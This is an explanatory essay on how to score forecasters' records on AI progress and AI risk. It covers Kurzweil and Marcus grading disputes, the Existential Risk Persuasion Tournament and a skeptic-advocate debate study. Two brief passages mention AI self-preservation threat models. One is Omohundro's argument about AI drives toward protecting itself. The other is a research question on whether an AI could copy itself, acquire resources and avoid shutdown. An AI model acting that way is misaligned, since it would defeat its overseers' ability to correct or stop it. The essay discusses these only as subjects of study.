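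Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News sharply criticized the project, in a discussion reproduced on frontpage. No human had verified the verdicts, and the main analysis included no record of why Claude had reached each one. One critic listed claims that the dataset counted as "supported", including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Others complained that most of Marcus's supported claims were ones that even AI enthusiasts accept, such as that language models make things up.

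Goldblatt accepted much of this and agreed that the dataset was closer to a "structured first draft" than a final verdict. He considered the overall accuracy a distraction and thought the differences between topics mattered more. Claude rated 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. Goldblatt found the evidence against Marcus strongest on the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, which Marcus repeated more often as contrary evidence accumulated. A simple percentage doesn't show this because it gives that claim the same weight as the one about the cat.

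Scores for Kurzweil's predictions vary the most. Kurzweil claims 86% accuracy. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, attributed the figure to 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Diamandis linked to a Wikipedia list of predictions. Luu found the version from that time and judged that 4 of the 59 ratable predictions had come true, or 7%. Counting three debatable cases as correct would make it 7 of 62, or 11%.

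The two figures come from different sets of predictions. Luu's list left out some of Kurzweil's failures, including his 2001 forecast that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. It also left out a success, his 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000. Luu was also strict about dates and counted near misses as misses. Even so, a fair grader would be very unlikely to get anywhere near 86%, and the few predictions Luu marked correct were mostly safe ones, such as that there would be no giant economic collapse.

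Stuart Armstrong had already tried using many graders. For the first round, he split the predictions about 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 statements. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all grade the same ones. Only 9 of the 18 volunteers took part. They judged about as many statements right as wrong, which Armstrong thought was good for predictions made ten years ahead. He concluded in *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

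Kurzweil did worse over twenty years. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong collected grades from 34 people on 105 statements, and more than half of the grades were the lowest possible. Luu and other readers then disagreed about how to turn the grades into a score. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* gives the number of predictions that count as true under four different rules, on a scale where 1 means true and 5 means false:

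| Rule for counting a prediction as true | Predictions out of 105 |
|---|---|
| the average grade is below 1.5 | 3 |
| the middle grade is 1 | 6 |
| the average grade is below 2 | 8 |
| the most common grade is 1 | 14 |

The highest count is nearly five times the lowest, though the people and their grades are the same. Part of the difference comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, would be very effective and widely used. The most common grade for this prediction was "true", but many people gave it a 4 or a 5, probably because they disagreed about what "widely used" meant.

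### Why partisans do not notice

People can bias their choice of examples deliberately or without meaning to. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment with 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the psychologists had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not.

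One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty. The other compared neighboring states with and without it. For half of the students on each side, the before-and-after results supported the death penalty and the neighboring-state results counted against it. For the other half, the results were swapped. The two sides' disagreement about the methods therefore could not be explained by a real difference in quality.

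The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, from −8 to +8. Supporters gave about 1.5 to the study that agreed with them and −1.6 to the one that did not. Opponents gave about −0.3 to the study on their side and −2.1 to the other. Both groups said that reading the two studies had strengthened their original opinion. Later researchers have questioned that last result, because people who say their opinion has hardened do not always report a stronger opinion when asked for it before and after. For judging track records, the relevant result is the difference in ratings. Someone who reads Yudkowsky's misses and Marcus's misses in the same sitting can sincerely find one list damning and the other trivial.

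In a second experiment, published in 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston looked for a way to reduce this bias. It helped to have people ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. A reader can check their judgment of a failed forecast by asking whether they would judge it the same way if someone on the other side had made it.

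Experts also judge their own forecasts leniently. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on forecasts he collected from 284 political and economic experts over roughly two decades. Experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had almost been right, had only been wrong about the timing, or had been thwarted by an unforeseeable event. Those whose forecasts had come true seldom suggested that they had almost been wrong.

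Tetlock also checked whether the experts changed their minds enough. He had asked some of them beforehand how likely an event would be if their own view of the world was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. He then used Bayes' theorem to calculate how much each expert should revise their opinion afterward. Those who had been wrong revised it by less than their earlier answers required.

People with very different views of the future commonly excuse wrong predictions as errors of timing. Kurzweil kept moving his optimistic forecasts to later dates, and Luu found defenders of Zitron who insisted he was "just early". Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who warned of overpopulation, wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s". He had also said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. When it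 did, he replied that it was having "all kinds of problems".

Being early is sometimes a valid defense of a missed forecast. It was for Herbert Simon, who correctly predicted that a computer would become chess champion but got the date wrong by thirty years. A reader who accepts this defense from Simon also has to accept it from capability skeptics and AI-risk advocates, and has to decide how late an event can be before the forecast counts as wrong.

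### Comparing two records fairly

The first step is to choose the predictions before looking at how they turned out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects AI to progress slowly, did this with his own predictions. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of them with dates as late as 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his annual gradings. Because the list is public, he can't quietly drop the failures, but he still grades them himself.

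Few people have left such a list, so someone else usually has to compile one. The collector will already know famous outcomes like AlphaGo's victory, but can avoid handpicking predictions by following a mechanical rule, such as taking every prediction with a date from every tenth article a person wrote in a given period. A random sample can be fairly small. If someone drew 20 of Carmen's 100 predictions at random, the sample would usually contain between 11 and 17 hits, which is imprecise but gives a very different impression from a list of ten misses.

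The graders also need to agree in advance on what vague words mean. They might read "probably" as 70% and "soon" as within five years, and allow every forecaster the same extra time before calling a dated prediction wrong. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) applied one set of methods to five cases from people with opposing views. The cases were the hopes of the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI, Kurzweil's forecasts, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of AI, those of the philosopher John Searle, and Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to develop certain drives, such as protecting themselves. Armstrong and his colleagues chose these cases because they were famous, so the comparison can show how to judge different kinds of prediction but not which camp is usually right.

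Important predictions should count for more than trivial ones. Suppose a critic of AI makes 90 small claims and gets 80 right, and makes 10 large ones and gets 3 right. The plain score is 83%. If each large claim counts as much as ten small ones, the score becomes

(80 + 3 × 10) ÷ (90 + 10 × 10) ≈ 58%

No weight is objectively correct, and a partisan who knows the outcomes can choose one to suit the conclusion. The two sides should therefore agree on the weights before anyone does the grading. One commenter on Goldblatt's dataset suggested another approach, giving less credit for a true claim when the writer used it to support a false one.

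Finally, the graders should come from both sides. Luu objected to Armstrong's assessments partly because so many of the volunteers read LessWrong. Scott Alexander thought he had won his bet about AI pictures until neutral evaluators noticed mistakes he had missed. Graders who disagree can publish both scores and say where they differ. Marcus gave himself 7 out of 7 for 2024 and Habryka gave him 3.25. Almost all of the gap comes from four predictions, about the number of models, the size of the advance, corporate adoption and profits, so a third person could concentrate on those.

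## Whether accurate forecasters disagree about AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoids most of the problems with handpicked predictions. Its organizers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers and asked people with opposing views for numerical forecasts. They also asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity by 2100. Researchers can therefore check whether the people who predicted the near future more accurately were more or less worried about AI.

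### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, who had proven accurate mostly on questions that resolved within two years. The other 89 were experts, including AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general.

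*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting exercise in which superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions online, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again before submitting new individual forecasts.

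The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive written reasons. They could not check forecasts about extinction by 2100 in time to award prizes, so for the distant questions they asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. They offered bonuses to people who did this well and also gave persuasive reasons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds. It also gives the medians for all causes in this table. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the medians for AI.

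| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe (a wider category) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| A catastrophe happens from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The AI experts rated extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Part of the gap may therefore come from a general tendency to expect or doubt disasters, rather than from views about AI.

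The choice of participants could bias the results even though nobody handpicked the predictions. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One suggested that the experts who agreed to spend months debating the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas. The organizers warned that the experts were not representative of their fields, so the 3% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

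People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which they answer. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. The size of this effect surprised a member of the institute's staff, who nevertheless expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had thought about the subject before. Even a much weaker effect could matter when one group's estimate is 0.38% and the other's is 3%.

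### How they did on AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three are standard tests for language models, namely MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

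| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. For the olympiad, the superforecasters predicted 2035, ten years too late, and the experts predicted 2030, five years too late. Their Brier scores on that question are about 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible.

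Multiplying each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened separates the groups more sharply. If the groups start with equal weight, the olympiad result leaves the experts with 79% and the superforecasters with 21%, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. This advantage is modest, since a single lucky guess could produce it and one opposite result of the same size would cancel it.

The four outcomes had largely the same cause, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Language models improved much faster after 2022 than most people expected, and a forecaster who missed this would probably miss all four. Multiplying the four ratios together, which gives about 65 to 1, would therefore overstate the case.

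The ratio also compares groups, so it does not show how much to trust any particular member. There were few AI specialists, and only nine answered the tournament's question about when advanced AI would arrive. Their median date was 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters. In this tournament, the group that expected faster progress also saw more danger. The experts' success in predicting progress may not be evidence that they are right about the danger, and the participants' other forecasts allow a more direct check.

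### Whether experts usually do better on AI

The experts' lead over the superforecasters on AI may not hold for other groups of experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt set up in mid-2021. Professional forecasters predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022 would be 12.7%, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model reached about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also reports that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

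Steinhardt's own forecasts for the following year were much better. The MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly below the middle of his predicted range, and the MMLU score, 86.4%, was somewhat above the middle. The contestants' forecasts were again too low. This is some reason, when judging how fast AI will progress, to prefer an individual with a good record on that subject over "experts" or "superforecasters" as a class.

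Forecasts of AI progress are also sometimes too high. Many forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, to be near 90% at the end of 2025, because scores tend to rise quickly once models start to do well on a test. The best score was closer to 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls this puzzling, since the forecasters' arguments seemed sound. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress would have improved accuracy in 2022 but made these forecasts worse.

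Surveys cover many more researchers than the tournament did. AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and again in 2023. In the first survey, the researchers as a group gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2060. In the second, that date was 2047. The typical respondent's estimate of the chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for instance by causing human extinction, was 5% both times. A large group, like an individual, can therefore change its forecast of when such AI will arrive without changing its estimate of the risk.

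The earlier date may reflect real learning from the new models. It may also reflect a tendency that Armstrong and his colleagues had found across many decades, which is to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, since 2047 is 24 years after the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open which explanation is right. It points to the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. Two surveys can give different averages simply because different people answered. With a fixed panel, researchers can see who changed their forecast after a surprise and whether the new forecast was better.

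### Accuracy on every subject

The 38 tournament questions that came due in 2025 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 600,000 tons a year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines captured 10,000.

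In both fields, the specialists expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made the specialists more accurate about AI and less accurate about the climate. Different experts answered in each field, so these results do not show that the AI specialists were wrong about hydrogen.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical scores. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

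However, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Bryan Caplan's winning streak had a similar cause. A method that assumes no change must have done badly on the olympiad question, but many small successes elsewhere could offset that.

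The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. So deferring to the whole group worked better than deferring to a random member, at least on questions about the next three years.

### Accuracy and worry

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. For every long-term risk, the correlation was close to zero and statistically insignificant, so more accurate forecasters showed no clear tendency to give higher or lower estimates than less accurate ones.

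This is the most direct evidence available on whether good forecasters side with AI-risk advocates or skeptics, and it favors neither. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far gives "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates deserve the most trust.

But a result close to zero does not rule out a real connection. With 169 people, a correlation has to be larger than about

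1.96 ÷ √(169 − 3) ≈ 0.15

before it clearly stands out from chance, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. If fewer people answered enough questions to receive a score, the threshold is higher.

Luck hides a connection further. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill, and the rougher the measure, the weaker any correlation with it will look. Suppose participants' scores on these questions would have a correlation of only 0.25 with their scores on another 38 of the same kind. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as

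0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

and researchers could easily miss it. The figure of 0.25 is an illustration, but nobody should expect a person's luck on three years of questions to average out completely.

The comparison also combines forecasters' scores across all subjects. Someone who foresaw the progress of language models but wrongly expected cheap hydrogen would get a middling score, and so would someone who was right about hydrogen but wrong about language models. For AI risk, a score on AI questions alone would be more relevant, although it would rest on fewer questions and so depend even more on luck.

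### The earlier sign that favored lower estimates

In 2023, before most of the questions had answers, the evidence seemed to favor risk skeptics. The institute had tested how well each participant could predict the other participants' forecasts, which it called "intersubjective accuracy". The participants who did best on this test gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI.

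The organizers hoped that skill at predicting other participants' forecasts might be an early sign of who would be right about the distant future. This is plausible, because someone who knows what others think has probably listened to their arguments, and the average of many forecasts is usually better than a single one. But nearly all participants underestimated AI progress, and when almost everyone is wrong in the same direction, a person can predict the others perfectly and still be wrong about the world. The 2025 scores measured accuracy against real events, and they showed no link between accuracy and lower risk estimates.

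One commenter on the 2023 announcement argued the other side. Scott Alexander had named a few forecasters who did especially well in his forecasting contests, including the group Samotsvety, the combined forecast of Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford. All three rated catastrophe from AI as more likely than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny, that some of these people belonged to overlapping communities, and that someone who shared their worry was more likely to notice the pattern. Those are good reasons to give it much less weight than the tournament's correlation, but it does show that a person can have an excellent record and still be worried about AI.

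### Eleven skeptics and eleven advocates

Readers of the 2023 results wondered whether the groups had disagreed because they barely understood each other. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI extinction, and that some of the "AI experts" might have jobs building robot arms. Peter McCluskey, a participant who was worried about AI, wrote that he had been "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022". Others complained of slow replies from a dozen anonymous users.

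The institute had looked into this in a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, before it published the tournament's results. It recruited 11 people from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their views well. It also recruited 11 AI-risk advocates, mostly safety researchers and others who knew AI well, whom the organizers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organizers started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Several of the advocates also had strong public records on short-term forecasts, so both sides included people with proven accuracy.

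The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. Skeptics and advocates argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarize the other's view. Most skeptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical advocate.

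The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| AI-risk advocates | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

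After two months, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried advocate. Six advocates lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The arguments they heard in the study seem to have had little effect on their estimates.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments, so lack of understanding does not explain their disagreement well. Doubt about AI's long-term abilities does not explain it either. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields of mental work, and the median advocate gave 88%.

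They did disagree about what would happen next and how fast. Participants estimated when AI would become the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median advocate said 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly and doubted that a long chain of theoretical reasoning could predict the future. The advocates argued that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction, and that something much more intelligent than humans might do the same to them.

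The strict definition of catastrophe accounts for a small part of the gap. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median rose to 1% and the advocates' to 32%. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the advocates 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being. Several skeptics also objected to the idea that they were unconcerned, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

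### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the best of these into 33 questions for quick forecasts, then chose four for closer study.

A good crux needs an answer that could go either way and would matter if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an advocate who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%; if not, it rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present estimate:

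0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The researchers rated how informative the answer to each question would be compared with learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. For at least half the participants in each group, at least one question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as knowing the outcome.

One of the best questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said that a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory had. The advocates said they would worry less if years passed and no such ability appeared. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical pair's disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

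On most other questions, the two groups were waiting for different evidence. The advocates cared most about progress in making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, while the skeptics wanted to see whether AI would help create lethal technologies or try to gain power. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether people they respected had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers thought this was probably because such a change would mean important new evidence had appeared. If so, both groups would be relying heavily on other people's judgment of that evidence.

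Economic growth from AI and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes. People on both sides had spent weeks looking for evidence that would change their estimate of the danger, and they did not expect news about how capable AI had become to change it much. They may have misjudged how they would react, and a few months of debate in 2023 may have missed some important questions. But a critic who trusts a superforecaster's estimate of the danger less because of the olympiad result is using a kind of evidence that the advocates in this study also mostly found uninformative.

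More of the 2022 tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would multiply the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' by nine. A no would shift the weight toward the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, the ratio of their 99% to the experts' 91%. A yes would be strong evidence that the experts understood the speed of AI progress better, but it would not settle most of the dispute about danger. The two groups from 2023 already agreed that AI would probably match people at most mental work by 2100, and their estimates of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

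## Whether both sides' mistakes should count the same

How accurately people predict AI progress has so far been a poor guide to who is right about the danger. Even so, some people would penalize one camp's failed predictions more than the other's. Critics of AI-risk advocates argue that advocates make an extraordinary claim and ask for burdensome action, and that many people before them wrongly predicted disaster. Critics of skeptics answer that wrongly predicting something will never happen is a worse mistake than predicting it too early, and that underestimating a danger can do far more harm than overestimating it.

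### Extraordinary claims

Many people think the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the bigger claim, and "AI may kill everyone" is a bigger claim than "life will go on much as before". This is a reason to ask advocates for strong evidence of the danger, but not to judge their past errors more severely than skeptics'.

Suppose that one in every hundred wolf-like animals in a park is a wolf and the rest are dogs. Two visitors each tell wolves from dogs correctly 90% of the time. If the first reports a dog, it was almost certainly a dog. If the second reports a wolf, the chance that it was one is only

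(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

A listener should doubt the second report much more, even though both visitors have equally good eyesight. If the listener also decides that anyone who reports a wolf must see badly, and assumes an accuracy of 60% instead of 90%, the chance that the wolf is real falls below 2%. But the listener has then counted the rarity of wolves twice. Readers who penalize advocates more than skeptics for wrong predictions make the same mistake. If they find extinction very unlikely, they can start from a low estimate and then treat everyone's past errors alike.

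People also disagree about how low that starting estimate should be. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that it is not extraordinary to say AI could be harmful. That is true, but advocates make a much stronger claim when they say there is a substantial chance of catastrophe.

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argues that every doomsday scenario needs a long sequence of steps and that a failure at any step would prevent the disaster. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes him in a survey of objections to the idea that AI is dangerous. If a scenario has six steps and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the disaster has a 26% chance (0.8⁶). Advocates can answer that there are many separate routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one leads there (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Wrong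 forecasts about Go or nanotechnology, whoever made them, don't show which calculation fits AI better.

adgeo argues in *adgeo s shortform* that the burden of proof can change sides while the data stay the same. Someone who tells people to put their savings into AI stocks has to show that progress will continue, because the buyers lose their money if it stops. But when the possible loss is human extinction, someone counting on progress to stop has more to prove.

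### The costs of being wrong

Advocates often ask for expensive measures, such as slowing AI development or restricting who may do it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions, though it concedes that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. The essay *red teaming existential risk from ai* asks how much individual liberty people should give up to reduce the risk, and recommends dismissing low-confidence, long-range forecasts.

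Acting on a false alarm can kill people. In 1967 Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass starvation, wanted to end emergency food aid to India because he considered the country "hopeless". He later endorsed a plan to stop aid to several such countries. India's harvests then grew so much that people ate more on average even as the population doubled. According to a passage that Luu reproduces, India and Egypt would almost certainly have suffered famines if donors had followed the plan.

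The opposite argument is that skeptics should lose more trust for wrongly reassuring people than advocates should for wrongly frightening them, because ignoring a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

Both arguments confuse how likely a danger is with how likely it must be before action makes sense. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*, it is worth taking when the probability *p* of the loss is high enough that

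*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

When the loss is 50 times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 2%. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% should refuse the precaution, and an advocate who puts it at 10% should accept it. If the precaution becomes ten times as expensive, the threshold rises to 20% and the advocate should refuse it too, even though AI is as dangerous as before. The costs affect what each of them should do given their estimate, but they aren't evidence of whose estimate is better.

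In the discussion of *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one participant makes a similar distinction between "conservative predictions" and "conservative decision-making", but doubts that it explains why people disagree about AI. Mixing the two can lead people to account for the same potential harm twice. For example, an advocate who privately believes the risk is 5% might say 15% to be on the safe side, and a listener might then add their own caution.

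A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast may still be worth having, because checking the kitchen takes little effort. But people who hear it should think toast is the most likely cause.

### Failed predictions of doom

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the disasters that people expected to destroy civilization. It concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

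Ehrlich is the usual example because his predictions were specific. On the first Earth Day, in 1970, he warned that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct in ten years. He also wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. In 2015 he said of his 1968 book that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today", though Luu had expected to find that he had softened his position with age. He was still warning of overpopulation in the 2020s, and he died in 2026.

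AI-risk advocates did not make Ehrlich's errors. Discounting Yudkowsky's judgment because Ehrlich was wrong about famine would be like discounting LeCun's because Piet Hut was wrong about Go. The history of failed alarms can lower a reader's starting estimate for claims of doom in general, but Palladium grants that each prediction also has its own reasoning, which should be examined separately.

Nobody seems to know how often predictions of doom from new technology fail. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, describes asking several people who work on AI safety for a dataset of past predictions. None of them knew of one. Like the list of Carmen's ten misses, a list of failed predictions can't show how often they fail without a count of all the predictions made.

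The comparisons are also often loose. According to algon33, in *the doomers were right*, LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. algon33 replies that many of the old worriers had a point, citing Socrates's warning that books would weaken people's memories and arguing that television and the internet did make people worse at reading complex works. But these harms, if they are real, are tiny compared with extinction, so they are no better a guide to AI than coffee is. Similarly, a teacher commenting on Astral Codex Ten said that whenever they say today's children are struggling, someone quotes Plato complaining about the young, as if that showed the teacher was wrong.

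Some alarms also look false because people listened to them. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air. Within twenty years they were doing so on an industrial scale. In the late 1990s, programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some countries that made little effort also had few problems. That may mean the alarm was exaggerated, or that those countries had fewer computers and used software that others had repaired.

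A fair scorer would therefore ask what the person giving a warning expected to happen if nobody acted, which is harder to check than whether the disaster came. This does little to excuse Ehrlich, because donors did not abandon India as he had advised, and farmers there avoided the famine by growing much more food.

### "Never" and "by 2030"

A skeptic who says that a computer will never do something is refuted the first time a computer does it. Someone who predicts that it will happen by 2030 and is wrong can still say that it will happen in 2035. The skeptic can't postpone the prediction in this way, so the skeptic's mistake looks worse.

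A forecast that comes true late can be as bad as a forecast of "never". Herbert Simon expected a computer to be chess champion by 1967, but that took until 1997. If we check at the end of each year whether a computer has beaten the champion yet, Simon's forecast is wrong for the 30 years from 1967 to 1996. A rival who had said "never" would be right until 1996 and wrong from 1997 onward, which will also make 30 years at the end of 2026. By this count, "never" becomes the worse forecast only after that.

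Most skeptics did not say "never". Hut and Coulom both hedged their forecasts about Go, and Ege Erdil does not rule out superhuman AI before 2029. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control over AI, which does not imply that it gave either a probability of zero.

Some skeptics did claim that something was impossible. LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn what happens to an object on a moving table, and Yampolskiy lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" among the common objections to worrying about AI. Equal discounting already deals with such claims. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens loses all their weight, so the rule needs no extra penalty for skeptics.

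Advocates, too, can avoid being proved wrong by saying that something will happen "eventually", because no event can refute a prediction without a deadline. If a skeptic's "never" counts as a forecast of 0%, an advocate's "eventually" should earn no credit until the predicted event happens.

### Predictions that nobody could survive to score

If a prediction of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to score it. Every such prediction that anyone has scored was therefore wrong, no matter how well the forecaster understood the danger.

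Suppose the real chance that some technology causes extinction is 20%. Gita says 20% and Hugo says 1%. If humanity survives, Gita's Brier score is 0.04 and Hugo's is 0.0001, so Hugo looks much better. If humanity dies out, Gita's score would be 0.64 and Hugo's 0.98, but nobody is there to work it out. Weighting the two outcomes by how likely they are gives

Gita: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

Hugo: 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.98 ≈ 0.20

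Gita made the better forecast, but survivors only ever see the outcome that favors Hugo.

Survival can still be evidence about how large a danger was. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe the alternative, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, people who keep surviving a supposed danger have some reason to think it was smaller than they feared.

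Even if survival counts fully as evidence, it usually changes forecasters' relative credibility only slightly. Someone who gave extinction a 1% chance gave survival 99%, and someone who gave extinction 10% gave survival 90%, so survival favors the first person over the second by a factor of only 1.1. But if someone was 95% sure of extinction by a certain date, survival past that date favors the person who said 1% over them by a factor of about 20.

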